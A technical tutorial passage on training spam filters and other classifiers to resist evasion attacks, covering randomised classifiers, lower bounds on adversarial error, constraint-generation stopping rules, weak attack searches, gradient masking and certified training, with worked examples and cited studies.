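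*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Loiseau and Roussillon, 2021) addresses the case where the defender does not know the attacker's objective. Loiseau and Roussillon start with no restriction on the classifiers, so even ten binary features give 1,024 inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ deterministic classifiers. They avoid handling this many by using threshold classifiers with only a few parameters.

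### The lowest error any classifier can reach

Randomising cannot remove every error, but we can compute how many must remain. Penka (2024), in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification*, looks for the lowest error rate that any classifier, randomised or not, can reach on a given dataset under attack.

Take three examples with three different labels at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and let the attacker move each by up to 0.55. The attacker can bring any two together at the midpoint between them, but not all three, because the centre is about 0.58 from each corner. At each midpoint, the classifier's probabilities for the two correct labels add up to at most 1. If uᵢ is the probability of getting example i right under attack, the best classifier therefore solves:

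maximise u₁ + u₂ + u₃ subject to u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, u₁ + u₃ ≤ 1 and u₂ + u₃ ≤ 1

The solution is 0.5 for each example, which gives an error rate of one half. A classifier that doesn't randomise can get only one of the three right, so its error rate is at least two thirds. Vos and Verwer's check on overlapping pairs guarantees only one error here, because any two of the pairs share an example.

In general, the programme has one constraint for every group of examples with different labels that the attacker can bring together. Ten classes of 100 examples each can have more than 10²⁰ such groups. Penka works with the dual, in which each group is a variable, so adding groups is column generation. Leaving groups out can lower the computed error rate but never raise it, so any collection of groups gives a lower bound on the best classifier's error rate, however poor the search for them. In the triangle,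 the bound is zero with no pairs, one third with one or two pairs, and one half with all three.

The search is called genetic because it makes new groups from old ones. It takes a parent group, which is one with a nonzero weight in the current solution, and adds an example from another class or swaps one example for another. It keeps the new group if the attacker can bring all its examples together. The solver can always return a solution with no more nonzero weights than there are examples, which limits the number of parents.

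Penka tested the search on 1,000 artificial points in ten overlapping classes. The search came within 1% of the true minimum error at every attack strength, in at most five minutes per run, even though there were nearly ten million groups at the largest strength. It did equally well on 3,000 small photographs in 30 classes, up to the strength at which listing every group took 45 minutes. For stronger attacks the search had not converged, so its lower bounds, though valid, may be well below the true minimum.

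In a second version, the attacker incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the distance moved. A new group can then improve the bound only if its uᵢ add up to more than 1 plus the penalty for bringing its members together. This is the violation test again, and it made the search converge much faster, except for the strongest attacks.

### Attackers who try again

The even mixture of filters A and B stops half of the spam. This matters much more to a spammer who sends millions of messages than to an attacker who needs only one success and can keep trying. If the server draws a new filter for each message, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

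Drawing one filter per sender and keeping it helps the spammer in this example. If the server blocks the reworded message, the spammer knows that filter B is running and disguises the link instead, and this second attempt always works. McMahan and colleagues point out that drawing once for the whole game has the same expected cost as drawing again at every step, but that the chance of at least one success can differ.

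*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) analyses a related threat, in which an attacker watches any number of randomised decisions and tries to work out the rule behind them. Suppose the defender uses one classifier with probability p and another otherwise, and the two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The attacker's best prediction is still wrong on a share Δ·min(p, 1 − p) of inputs. If p = 0.5 and the classifiers disagree on 20% of inputs, the attacker is wrong on 10%.

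In their basic model, the defender weighs this benefit against accuracy and should either randomise evenly or always use the more accurate classifier. Suppose the two classifiers have error rates of 5% and 10% and disagree on 20% of inputs. If confusing the attacker matters as much as accuracy, the defender should randomise evenly, but if it gets only a tenth of the total weight, the defender should always use the more accurate classifier. In tests on Enron email, the benefit of randomising shrank as the defender trained on more data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

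These results cover an attacker who learns by watching, but not one who resends blocked messages, because an attacker who can't predict the next draw can still try again. The trainer can account for retries by including them in the attack set. If the spammer has two attempts, an attack is a pair of messages, and the loss is 1 if either gets through. The best mixture of A and B then has a worst-case loss of 0.75 if the server draws a new filter for each message, and 1 if it uses the same filter for both. With more attempts, the loss under new draws also approaches 1, so the mixture protects against a determined attacker only if something else, such as a fee or a suspended account, limits the number of attempts.

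## Deciding when to stop

Constraint generation gives the trainer a working classifier after every round, so the loop can stop at any point. How much the trainer can then claim about the classifier depends on the reason for stopping. The table assumes a worst-case attacker and an exact search:

| Stop when | What this proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds no new attack | The classifier is optimal on the training messages | A weak search also finds nothing |
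| Every violation is below a tolerance | The objective is above the optimum by at most the sum of the violations | Small violations add up over many messages |
| The gap between the two bounds is small | The best saved classifier is within the gap of the optimum | The size of the gap depends on the scale of the objective |
| The objective or the weights barely change | Nothing | Progress can stall and then resume |
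| A fixed number of rounds has passed | Nothing, for the ordinary loop | The number may come from an easier problem |

In retraining, the first rule proves only that the training loss is an upper bound on the adversarial loss.

Joachims and colleagues apply the tolerance to each example separately. With 500 malicious messages and a tolerance of 0.01, the objective could still be 5 above the optimum. The gap is usually much smaller because many messages have no violation, so the trainer should add up the actual violations to get a tighter bound.

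Zhang, Saha and Vishwanathan, in *Lower Bounds on Rate of Convergence of Cutting Plane Methods*, point out that rescaling the objective rescales the gap. Dividing the whole objective by 1,000 also divides the gap by 1,000 but leaves the classifier unchanged. It is therefore more informative to express the gap as a percentage of the objective. The trainer should also record the largest violation, because a gap of 1 could come from one spam message that still gets through or from 500 messages whose losses are each 0.002 too high.

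The lower bound can stall while damaging attacks remain, as it did in the three-feature example, so an unchanged objective is not evidence of convergence. Small changes in the weights can be just as misleading. With a proximal penalty of γ = 10, the first step from (2,0,0) in that example changes no weight by more than 0.045, but the worst attack still has a loss of 1.91.

A trainer can stop after a fixed number of rounds and still have a guarantee, but only with a different algorithm. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues, 2014) describes one that keeps a single current attack per constraint instead of a pool. In each round, the algorithm moves every attack a small step in the direction that increases the violation of its constraint, then solves the ordinary problem against the current attacks. The final answer is the average of the solutions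 from all rounds.

If the attack set is convex and the score is linear, every constraint holds to within 2ε after G²D²/ε² rounds. D is the largest distance between two attacks, and G bounds how fast a constraint changes with the attack. For a linear filter, G is the largest permitted length of the weight vector. With G = 5, D = 2 and ε = 0.1, the method takes 10,000 rounds. Those rounds only determine whether some classifier reaches a given objective value, so the trainer has to repeat them for several values to find the lowest achievable one.

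### From a violation to a bound on the objective

When the classifier must resist every attack, the messages have no slack variables. The sum of the violations then no longer gives the gap, but Mutapcic and Boyd derive a bound that needs only the largest violation.

Suppose every attack must score at least 1. The master problem has value p, and the worst attack on the current filter scores 1 − v, so v is the largest violation. The trainer also has a second filter, with objective value q, that is strictly robust, meaning that every attack on it scores at least 1 + r for some r > 0.

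Now mix the two filters' weights, with a share θ from the strictly robust filter. Each attack's score is mixed in the same proportion, so it is at least:

θ(1 + r) + (1 − θ)(1 − v)

This equals 1 when θ = v/(v + r), so with that share the mixture satisfies every constraint. Because the objective is convex, the mixture's objective is at most p + θ(q − p). The optimum V* can't be higher than that. To simplify the bound, let p₀ be the master problem's value before the trainer added any attacks. Since p is at least p₀ and v + r is at least r:

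p ≤ V* ≤ p + βv, where β = (q − p₀)/r

Suppose the master problem's value was 3.0 without attacks and is now 4.10, and the largest violation is 0.05. An older, stricter filter gives every attack a score of at least 1.5 and has an objective of 9.0. Then β = (9.0 − 3.0)/0.5 = 12, and the optimum lies between 4.10 and 4.70. The mixture, a weighted average with one eleventh on the older filter and ten elevenths on the current one, satisfies every constraint and has an objective of at most 4.55.

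The trainer can compute β before the first round and use it to choose a tolerance. With β = 12, a tolerance of 0.01 guarantees that the final master value is within 0.12 of the optimum.

A linear filter with an unpenalised constant always has a strictly robust alternative, which sets the weights to zero and gives every message a high score, but this blocks all mail. With 100 legitimate messages, the resulting β is always above 100, so a violation of 0.05 leaves a range of more than 5. A strictly robust filter that still delivers most legitimate mail gives a much more useful bound.

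Like the earlier upper bound, this one is valid only if the search is exact, both for v and for r.

### How many rounds to expect

The loop must end if the set of attacks is finite, but with trillions of possible attacks, this guarantee doesn't help predict when. Mutapcic and Boyd also use their distance argument to derive a limit of (RG/V + 1)ⁿ rounds, where n is the number of unknowns, R is the radius of the region that contains the solutions, V is the tolerance, and G is an upper bound on how fast the constraints change with the solution. Their proof uses a diameter where it needs a radius, so the limit should be (2RG/V + 1)ⁿ.

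If RG/V is 100, the corrected limit for 1,501 unknowns is about 10³⁴⁵⁷ rounds. Mutapcic and Boyd say the actual number is typically vastly smaller.

Structural support vector machines have better limits because their objective includes a quadratic penalty on the weights. With one slack per example, the number of constraints needed to reach a tolerance ε is at most proportional to n/ε², where n is now the number of training examples. With a single shared slack, the number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/ε and doesn't depend on n. Each round still searches once per example, so *A Multi-Plane Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Training Structural SVMs* (2014) compares the two versions by the number of search calls, which is at most proportional to n/ε² with one slack per example and n/ε with a shared slack.

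Zhang and colleagues give an explicit upper limit on the number of rounds for the single-slack version and show that its dependence on 1/ε cannot be improved in general. They construct a dataset in which each example has its own feature. The cutting planes can reveal these features one at a time, so the method needs about 2/(3ε) rounds. At ε = 0.01, that is about 67 rounds, compared with an upper limit of about 800. They note that the method converges significantly faster on practical problems than the theory predicts.

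In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) count calls to the attack oracle. They assume that some classifier in the chosen class makes no errors under attack. Their algorithm, CycleRobust, goes through the training examples one by one, updates the classifier after each successful attack and stops after a full pass with no successful attack.

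The limit depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in the class labels them all correctly. Suppose a filter has a fixed score and the trainer only chooses among 1,024 thresholds. A learner that always tries the middle remaining threshold rules out half of those left with each mistake, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. With 500 training messages, CycleRobust then needs at most 10 passes with a successful attack and one without, for a maximum of 5,500 calls.

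No algorithm can avoid this dependence altogether. For some attack sets, choosing among the 1,024 thresholds takes at least about five calls to the attack search, even if the trainer knows exactly what unmodified mail looks like, so more ordinary data cannot replace the search.

For a linear filter on 1,000 binary features, the Littlestone dimension is at most a million, so the same calculation gives a limit of about 500 million calls. The limit on successful attacks also holds when the attacker is imperfect. But when an imperfect attacker stops succeeding, there may still be successful attacks that it missed.

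The observed counts are far lower than these limits:

| Method | Observed |
|---|---|
| Mutapcic and Boyd's loop | Typically about 10 rounds |
| The same loop, designing an array of 40 antennas | 20 rounds at a tolerance of 0.0001, with a very good design after 10 |
| The same loop, controlling two masses joined by springs | 6 rounds |
| Structural support vector machines with a single slack | Under a few hundred constraints, one per round |
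| RAD, the retraining loop of Li and colleagues | 5 to 20 rounds |

It seems reasonable to plan for about 20 rounds. If the loop is still finding large violations after several hundred rounds, the trainer should check for an inaccurate solver or illegal attacks. A weak search for attacks ends the loop sooner, so finishing in few rounds is not evidence of a good classifier.

### Dropping attacks from the pool

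A trainer can drop inactive attacks, which are those whose constraints are satisfied by a margin. Mutapcic and Boyd suggest keeping three to five times as many constraints as there are unknowns, starting with the most violated. Their published convergence proof does not cover dropping constraints, although they say it can be extended to do so.

Careless pruning can cause the loop to cycle. Suppose a filter counts how often "free" and "winner" occur in a message, and its score is the weighted sum of the two counts minus 1. A spam message contains each word once, and the spammer can replace either word with a second copy of the other. The objective is 0.1‖w‖₁ plus the slack.

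For zero loss, the original message requires the two weights to add up to at least 2. The attack "free free" requires a weight of at least 1 on "free", and "winner winner" requires the same for "winner". The loop can then go as follows:

1. The solver returns (2,0). The search finds "winner winner", which has a loss of 2, and the trainer adds it.
2. The solver returns (0,2). "Winner winner" now scores 3, so its constraint is inactive and the trainer drops it. The search finds "free free", which also has a loss of 2.
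3. The solver returns (2,0), the trainer drops "free free", and the search finds "winner winner" again.

With both attacks in the pool, the only optimal weights are (1,1), and the loop would end.

When the problem is convex and the attack set is finite, the trainer can prevent cycling by pruning only if the master problem's value has risen since it last pruned. Dropping inactive constraints doesn't lower the optimal value, so each pruning happens at a higher value than the one before. The loop therefore can't return to an earlier pruned pool, and there are only finitely many pools. In the example, the value stays at 0.2, so the trainer prunes at most once and the loop reaches (1,1).

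The trainer can also store dropped attacks outside the master problem and score them before starting a new search. *Learning a Loopy Model For Semantic Segmentation Exactly* (2013) prunes unused constraints and keeps the last few search results for each training example. Storing attacks saves searches but doesn't prevent cycling by itself, because the trainer could keep restoring and dropping the same two attacks.

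### Overfitting to the pool

Training chooses the weights to give a low loss on the pool, so a low loss there is weak evidence of robustness. If one search supplied every attack, the classifier may have learned to resist only the kinds of attack that search tends to find. For example, a search that always tries the most innocent-looking words first may never add a rarer combination that works just as well. Running a different search on the same messages can reveal attacks that the first one missed.

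The classifier may also resist attacks on the training messages but not on new ones. Montasser and colleagues note that there was no formal guarantee that adversarial training protects new inputs, even against the search used in training. Other researchers had found that common forms of adversarial training for deep neural networks do not provide this protection.

The trainer can detect overfitting by attacking a separate validation set after each round. If the training objective improves while more attacks on the validation set succeed, further rounds are probably fitting the training messages too closely. The trainer can then go back to a classifier from an earlier round, and the upper bound computed in that round is still valid for it.

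### The final check

Before relying on the classifier, the trainer should attack it with a stronger search than the one used in training. If the search has an effort setting, such as the number of restarts, Mutapcic and Boyd recommend using the maximum for the last test.

In the problem with two masses, the training search tried only the 64 corners of a box of possible masses, spring stiffnesses and damping strengths. Afterwards, several local searches from those corners and a test of 100,000 random points found nothing worse than the worst corner. The training search was therefore judged very likely, though not certain, to be exact. Testing 100,000 random points is reasonable for six uncertain quantities, but would almost certainly miss the worst attack on a spam filter with 1,000 words. For such a filter, restarts, a different kind of search, or an exact solver would be a better use of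 the effort.

The test also needs messages that were not used to train or choose the classifier. If the search fails on all of N randomly chosen messages, the trainer can be 95% confident that the search would succeed on fewer than about 3/N of similar messages. To claim a success rate of at most 1%, the trainer therefore needs about 300 messages with no successes.

Testing against attackers who differ from the one assumed in training is worthwhile. Li and colleagues trained RAD against one cost function and attacked it with another, and it held up well. They also tested it on emails that people had rewritten to get past a spam filter. The people were much less effective than the automated search, which suggests automated tests may overstate the risk from human spammers, though this test used only 10 original emails.

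Finally, the trainer should measure accuracy on unmodified messages, because making a classifier robust can reduce it. The antenna problem, where the aim was a low gain in unwanted directions, shows a similar loss. With the antennas exactly in place, the robust design had a gain of 0.205, about 80 times that of the ordinary design. The robust design's gain rose only to 0.212 in the worst case, whereas the ordinary design was extremely sensitive to small errors in position. A robust spam filter loses accuracy on unmodified messages mostly by blocking legitimate mail.

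### A worked log

Suppose a trainer runs the loop on 500 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, with a tolerance of 0.01. The words have unequal costs, so the trainer uses a greedy search with five restarts and switches to an exact solver when that search finds nothing:

| Round | Search | Attacks added | Largest violation | Lower bound | Objective under attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
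| 1 | greedy | 430 | 2.60 | 41.0 | 655.0 |
| 2 | greedy | 310 | 1.90 | 58.2 | 301.7 |
| 3 | greedy | 265 | 2.10 | 58.2 | 338.9 |
| 4 | greedy | 140 | 1.20 | 66.9 | 131.3 |
| 5 | greedy | 75 | 0.80 | 69.8 | 93.1 |
| 6 | greedy | 38 | 0.45 | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| 7 | greedy | 9 | 0.15 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| 8 | greedy | 0 | 0 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| 8 | exact | 21 | 0.60 | 72.4 | 77.9 |
| 9 | exact | 6 | 0.12 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
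| 10 | exact | 0 | 0.008 | 73.7 | 73.8 |

The lower bound did not move in round 3, although the classifier was still far from optimal. In round 8 the greedy search found no attacks, but the exact search found 21 on the same classifier. The greedy totals of 72.9 and 72.4 were below the final lower bound of 73.7, so they were not valid upper bounds.

Round 10 is a sound place to stop. The filter's objective is at most 0.1, or about 0.14%, above the lowest that any linear filter could reach on these messages against these attacks. The trainer then tests it on 300 fresh spam messages and 1,000 fresh legitimate ones:

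| Test | Ordinary filter | Filter from round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training spam missed under exact attack | 430 of 500 (86%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| Fresh spam missed under exact attack | 261 of 300 (87%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |
| Fresh spam missed, unmodified | 9 of 300 (3%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Fresh legitimate mail blocked | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) |

The filter is much harder to evade than the ordinary one, but its miss rate on new spam is probably between 11% and 19%, higher than the 5% on the training messages. More rounds would not help, because the filter is already almost optimal for the problem the trainer set.

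If the operator can accept blocking at most 1% of legitimate mail, the filter is not ready to use. The trainer could give legitimate mail more weight and collect more training messages, which should narrow the difference between 5% and 15%. Either change creates a new training problem, so the loop has to run again. The next final check will need new messages, because the results on the current ones have influenced the design.

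## Training with attack searches that miss the best attack

In round 8 of the worked log, the greedy search found no attacks, but an exact solver then found 21 on the same classifier. A trainer without an exact solver would have stopped at round 8 and missed them. Exact search often takes too long to finish on tree ensembles and neural networks, so many trainers must work without it and need to know what the loop still guarantees.

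### What a weak search can still do

Against a worst-case attacker, any legal attack whose loss exceeds the message's slack is one of the constraints of the full problem, even if it isn't the worst attack. Adding it brings the master problem closer to the full one, and the master problem's optimal value remains a lower bound on V*. The loop still ends, because the earlier arguments that it ends use only violations the search has found.

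When the search can miss the best attack, the upper bound no longer holds, as we saw from the greedy totals in the log. Failing to find a better attack then doesn't prove that the classifier is optimal, so the trainer no longer has a sound reason to stop. Mutapcic and Boyd say that with an approximate search we can claim only that the method would have solved the problem if the search had been exact.

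They tested this on their 50-variable problem by replacing the exact search with a general-purpose solver set to a relative accuracy of only 10%. The loop made progress with both searches but converged faster with the exact one, which found every violated constraint and so added more per round.

The trainer should make two changes to the loop when the search is weak. The first is to count negative violations as zero in the total in step 4. Violations can be negative because a weak search, unlike an exact one, can return an attack milder than those already in the pool. They should count as zero because the pool already contains an attack with a loss equal to the slack (unless the slack is zero).

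A weak attack search also affects which classifier to save. The loop saves the one with the lowest total, but a total can be low either because the classifier is good or because the search missed strong attacks on it. Picking the lowest of many totals favours classifiers for which the search missed such attacks. It is safer to save the few classifiers with the lowest totals and use a stronger search to compare them at the end.

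### How far the classifier can be from the best

The upper bound comes back if the trainer can limit how much the search misses. Suppose the attack found on message i has a loss within ηᵢ of the worst possible. Then:

true objective ≤ objective under the attacks found + Σ over malicious i of ηᵢ

With 500 malicious messages and an ηᵢ of 0.02 for each, the true objective is at most 10 above the reported one. If the loop stopped because no violation exceeded a tolerance ε, the classifier's true objective is within 500·(ε + 0.02) of the optimum.

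The trainer can often get ηᵢ from the solver. A mixed-integer solver that runs out of time usually reports the best attack it found and an upper limit on the loss any attack could cause, and ηᵢ is the difference between that limit and the loss from the attack it found. If the solver finishes on 480 messages and times out on 20 with an average difference of 0.3, the trainer adds 20 × 0.3 = 6 to the total to get a valid upper bound.

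Other searches guarantee a fraction of the worst loss. Suppose the search always finds at least a share α of it, and the loop stops with no violations. The worst loss on message i is then at most ξᵢ/α. Since the benign losses and the penalty are never negative, dividing them by α as well can only raise the total:

V* ≤ true objective ≤ (master problem's value)/α ≤ V*/α

With α = 0.8, the classifier's objective is at most 25% above the lowest possible.

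The search in Mutapcic and Boyd's antenna problem has a guarantee of this kind. The antenna gain is the length of a complex number, which equals the largest real part the number can have after a rotation. The search tries 36 rotations, 10° apart, and computes the worst antenna positions exactly for each. One of the 36 rotations is always within 5° of the best one, and Mutapcic and Boyd put the resulting error at no more than 0.76%.

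For classifiers, guaranteeing even a small fraction α of the maximum hinge loss is a strong requirement, because the search must find some loss whenever there is any. Such a search therefore always determines whether the attacker can cause a loss. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that a question of this kind is NP-complete for tree ensembles, so no fast search can meet the guarantee on every ensemble unless all NP problems have fast algorithms.

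A more realistic guarantee is that the search achieves at least a fraction α of the largest possible fall in the score. If α is 0.75 and the search lowers a message's score by 0.9, from 2.0 to 1.1, the reported loss is zero. The largest possible fall is at most 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, so the true worst score is at least 0.8 and the true loss is at most 0.2.

### Training moves weight to where the search is blind

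These guarantees require the search to be good on the classifier that training ends with. In the three-feature example, suppose the search can find the deletion of feature 1 or 2 but always misses the deletion of feature 3:

| Round | Weights | Worst attack found | Reported objective | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,0,0) | delete feature 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | (0,2,0) | delete feature 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
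| 3 | (0,0,2) | none | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The loop stops in round 3 and reports an objective of 0.2 for a filter whose true objective is 2.2. It never reaches the best filter, (1,1,1), which has an objective of 0.3. The 0.2 is still a valid lower bound on the best objective.

The search found the best attack on the classifiers in rounds 1 and 2, so measuring ηᵢ there would have given zero. On the final classifier, ηᵢ is 2. Once the pool contains the other two deletions, (0,0,2) is the only optimal solution, so the solver could not have avoided this by choosing a different corner. Each attack in the pool penalises reliance on the feature it deletes. Relying on feature 3 still carries no penalty, so training puts all the weight there.

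A search that misses the deletion of feature 3 only half the time would do much less harm. The loop would stop at (0,0,2) with probability 1/2 if the trainer stopped after one search that found no better attack, and with probability 1/8 if the trainer required three such searches in a row, each with fresh random starts. If the search misses the same attack every time, repeating it doesn't help, and the trainer needs a different search method.

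### Gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting

Training a linear filter can exploit the attacks a search misses only by moving weight between features. Training a neural network can also change the shape of its score so that a gradient search goes in the wrong direction, an effect researchers call gradient masking.

Suppose an attacker can shift one feature by any u between −1 and 1. The score is 2 + u up to u = 0.1, then falls in a straight line to −1 at u = 1. At the original input, u = 0, the score rises with u, so a search that follows the gradient to lower the score moves left to u = −1, where the score is 1 and the loss is zero. The worst attack is u = 1, where the score is −1 and the loss is 2.

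Smaller steps from the same starting point would also go left. A random start finds the worst attack if it lands to the right of 0.1, which happens 45% of the time, so five random starts would all miss it about 5% of the time. The bump at 0.1 does not raise the network's training loss, because no attack in the training data has crossed it.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which make it hard for gradient-based searches to find successful attacks. Using attacks designed to get around this problem, they broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partially.

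Masking can also appear suddenly during training. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained networks against attacks that take a single gradient step. In some runs, accuracy under a many-step attack fell to about zero within one pass through the data, while the network still resisted the single-step attack. They called this catastrophic overfitting, and testing with only the training attack would not have revealed it.

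To fix this, they started each single-step attack from a random point and stopped training when accuracy under a many-step attack dropped on a small sample. This gave 45% accuracy under many-step attack on small colour photographs after six minutes of training. They used the weak search for nearly all the training and the strong one only to decide when to stop, as constraint generation suggests.

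### Two searches on the same loan data

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, measured how much the choice of search matters on data with legality rules. They attacked a neural network that decides on loan applications, using rejected applications that the attacker wanted the network to accept. One search followed the gradient with a penalty for illegal inputs. The other was a genetic search that tried to get the application accepted, change it little and keep it legal, all at once. The figures are the percentages of applications on which each search succeeded:

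| Training of the network | Gradient search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.85 | 97.48 |
| Retrained on attacks from the gradient search | 8.78 | 94.90 |
| Retrained on attacks from the genetic search | 2.70 | 85.20 |
| Extra features and constraints added | 0.00 | 80.43 |

After retraining on genetic attacks, the genetic search still had a success rate of 85.20%, compared with 2.70% for the gradient search. Testing with only the gradient search would therefore have greatly overstated the classifier's robustness.

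The comparison is fair because both retrained networks used the same number of attacks, made from the same original applications. The network retrained on attacks from the stronger genetic search resisted both searches better than the one retrained on gradient attacks. Retraining on gradient attacks slowed the genetic search at first, but the benefit shrank as the search ran longer.

Weak searching in training explains only part of the 85.20%. Simonetto and colleagues allowed the test attacks four times the distance they had allowed in training, so some successful attacks were outside the set that the network had trained against. They also describe a single round of retraining, whereas a loop would have attacked the retrained network and continued. On a second network, which detects traffic from hijacked computers, retraining on attacks from the genetic search cut that search's success rate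 from 100% to 0.8%. The gradient search had found no legal attack on this network even before retraining, so a loop that relied on it would have stopped in the first round.

The last row of the table looks like deliberate gradient masking. Simonetto and colleagues picked pairs of important features and added a binary feature for each pair, equal to 1 if exactly one of the two was at or above its average. They required every attack to keep the new features consistent with the old ones. Such a feature has no useful gradient, and the gradient search could no longer produce a legal attack.

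The genetic search also did worse, and its success against the network that detects hijacked computers fell from 100% to zero. But this may not give much protection, because the new features are calculated from the old ones, and the lender's software would fill them in correctly for any application submitted. The extra constraints hinder a program that edits the features one by one, but they don't rule out any application that was possible before. A search that recalculated the new features after every change would be a better test.

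### Searches that fall short and relaxations that go too far

A trainer can replace a search that may underestimate the worst loss with a relaxation that may overestimate it, such as the fractional word choices in the second section. Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs When Exact Inference Is Intractable*, compared the two approaches for models that predict whole structures. They call greedy methods undergenerating, because these methods search too few wrong outputs, and relaxations overgenerating, because relaxations search too many.

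The spam filter from the first section can illustrate both. Let the spammer pad the message containing "free" and "winner", which scores 2.0, with a budget of 4. "Meeting" (weight −1.2) and "agenda" (−0.9) each cost 2, and "regards" (−0.7) costs 1. A greedy search takes the words with the largest fall in score per unit of cost:

| Method | Words added | Score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | regards, meeting | 0.1 | 0.9 |
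| Exact search | meeting, agenda | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Relaxation with fractional words | regards, meeting, half of agenda | −0.35 | 1.35 |

The greedy search misses an attack that gets the spammer's message past the filter. It gives a lower bound of 0.9 on the worst loss, and the relaxation, which overstates that loss, gives an upper bound of 1.35. Both bounds are quick to compute and don't require an exact search.

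Training affects the two kinds of error very differently. Let T(w) be the true objective of classifier w, L(w) the objective that a weak search reports and H(w) the objective under a relaxation, so that L(w) ≤ T(w) ≤ H(w). Let w* be the best classifier, with T(w*) = V*. If the trainer minimises H and gets w_H, then:

T(w_H) ≤ H(w_H) ≤ H(w*) = V* + (overshoot at w*)

If the trainer minimises L and gets w_L, then:

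T(w_L) = L(w_L) + (shortfall at w_L) ≤ V* + (shortfall at w_L)

A relaxation therefore has to be accurate only at the best classifier, and training cannot affect its accuracy there. A weak search, however, has to be accurate at whichever classifier training selects, and training selects classifiers for which the search underestimates the best attack. In the three-feature example, the search falls short of the best attack by 0 at the first two classifiers and by 2 at the one that training returns.

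The experiments by Finley and Joachims fit this argument, since models trained with relaxations were more robust than those trained with greedy methods. The relaxed models also tended not to produce fractional predictions, even though the relaxation allowed them. This is probably because training penalises the overshoot that fractional outputs cause, which moves the weights towards values where the relaxation is nearly exact. These results concern structured prediction, and a relaxation for evasion attacks could be much looser.

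For neural networks, the corresponding approach is called certified training. The simplest version computes the range of values that each unit can take under attack, layer by layer, and trains against the worst score those ranges allow. It overshoots the true worst loss because it treats the units as independent. Suppose u can be anything from −1 to 1, one unit outputs max(0, u), another outputs max(0, −u), and the score is 1 minus their sum. Each unit can reach 1, so the ranges allow a score of −1 and a loss of 2. But the units cannot reach 1 at the same time, so the true worst score is 0, with a loss of 1.

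Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used a tighter relaxation and its dual to train a handwritten-digit classifier. The resulting network provably misclassifies fewer than 5.8% of test images under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. No attack search, however strong, could have established that bound, but training against impossible attacks can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

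Ignoring the legality rules is a crude relaxation that can invalidate both the lower and upper bounds. When Simonetto and colleagues ran a standard gradient attack that ignored the rules on a network that detects hijacked computers, it fooled the network every time but never produced a legal input. Adding such attacks to the pool would invalidate the lower bound. The search's total isn't an upper bound either, because the search can miss the best attack even when illegal inputs are allowed.

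The two methods may be most useful together. A weak search finds legal attacks for the pool, which keeps the lower bound valid, and a relaxation of the final classifier gives the upper bound. If the bounds are close, they prove that the classifier is near-optimal without an exact search.

### Weak searches with a guarantee for a smaller attacker

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, found another way to get a guarantee from an inexact search. They studied classifiers whose score is a polynomial in the features and attackers who can move each feature by up to δ. A degree-2 polynomial includes products of pairs of features, so a filter that uses one can react to two words occurring together.

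The search finds an attack at least as damaging as the best one within δ, but it may move features by up to γ·δ, for some γ of at least 1, so the attack may be illegal. The trainer avoids this by running the search with a range of δ/γ, which keeps every returned attack within δ and makes it a valid constraint. If this search finds no violation, none exists within δ/γ.

For example, with a true range of 0.3 and γ = 3, training would use only legal attacks and end with a guarantee for changes of up to 0.1. Awasthi and colleagues prove that this works in polynomial time if some classifier of the chosen kind makes no errors under the full range of attacks. They use the ellipsoid method, which, like constraint generation, needs only a procedure that returns violated constraints.

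For linear classifiers, γ is 1, so the search can find the best attack without exceeding δ. For degree-2 polynomials, γ grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features. The search replaces each feature's change with a vector, which turns the problem into a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that solvers can handle. It then uses a random direction to turn each vector back into a number. With constant probability, the resulting attack is at least as damaging as the best attack within δ and exceeds that range by at most a factor of γ, so a few repetitions are enough.

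The semidefinite programme is a relaxation, so when even its optimum fails to change the label, the classifier is provably safe on that input. Awasthi and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, any polynomial-time algorithm for degree-2 classifiers must lose some range, because none can keep γ below a certain power of the logarithm of the number of features.

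In convex problems, a single small step per round can replace a full search. The method of Ben-Tal and colleagues in the previous section moves each attack a little in every round and then solves the ordinary training problem. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2016) takes a small step on the training problem too, instead of solving it fully. The number of rounds this method needs for a given accuracy hardly depends on the number of unknowns or constraints. In preliminary tests on portfolio problems, it was slower than the older methods on small instances but faster on large ones.

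Each of these attacks may be far from the worst one for the current classifier, but over all the rounds, the attacks chosen by the update rule provably do nearly as much total damage as the best single attack would have done if used in every round. Averaging the classifiers then gives one that resists every attack almost as well as the classifiers, on average, resisted the attacks they faced during training. Both steps need conditions that a neural network doesn't usually meet.

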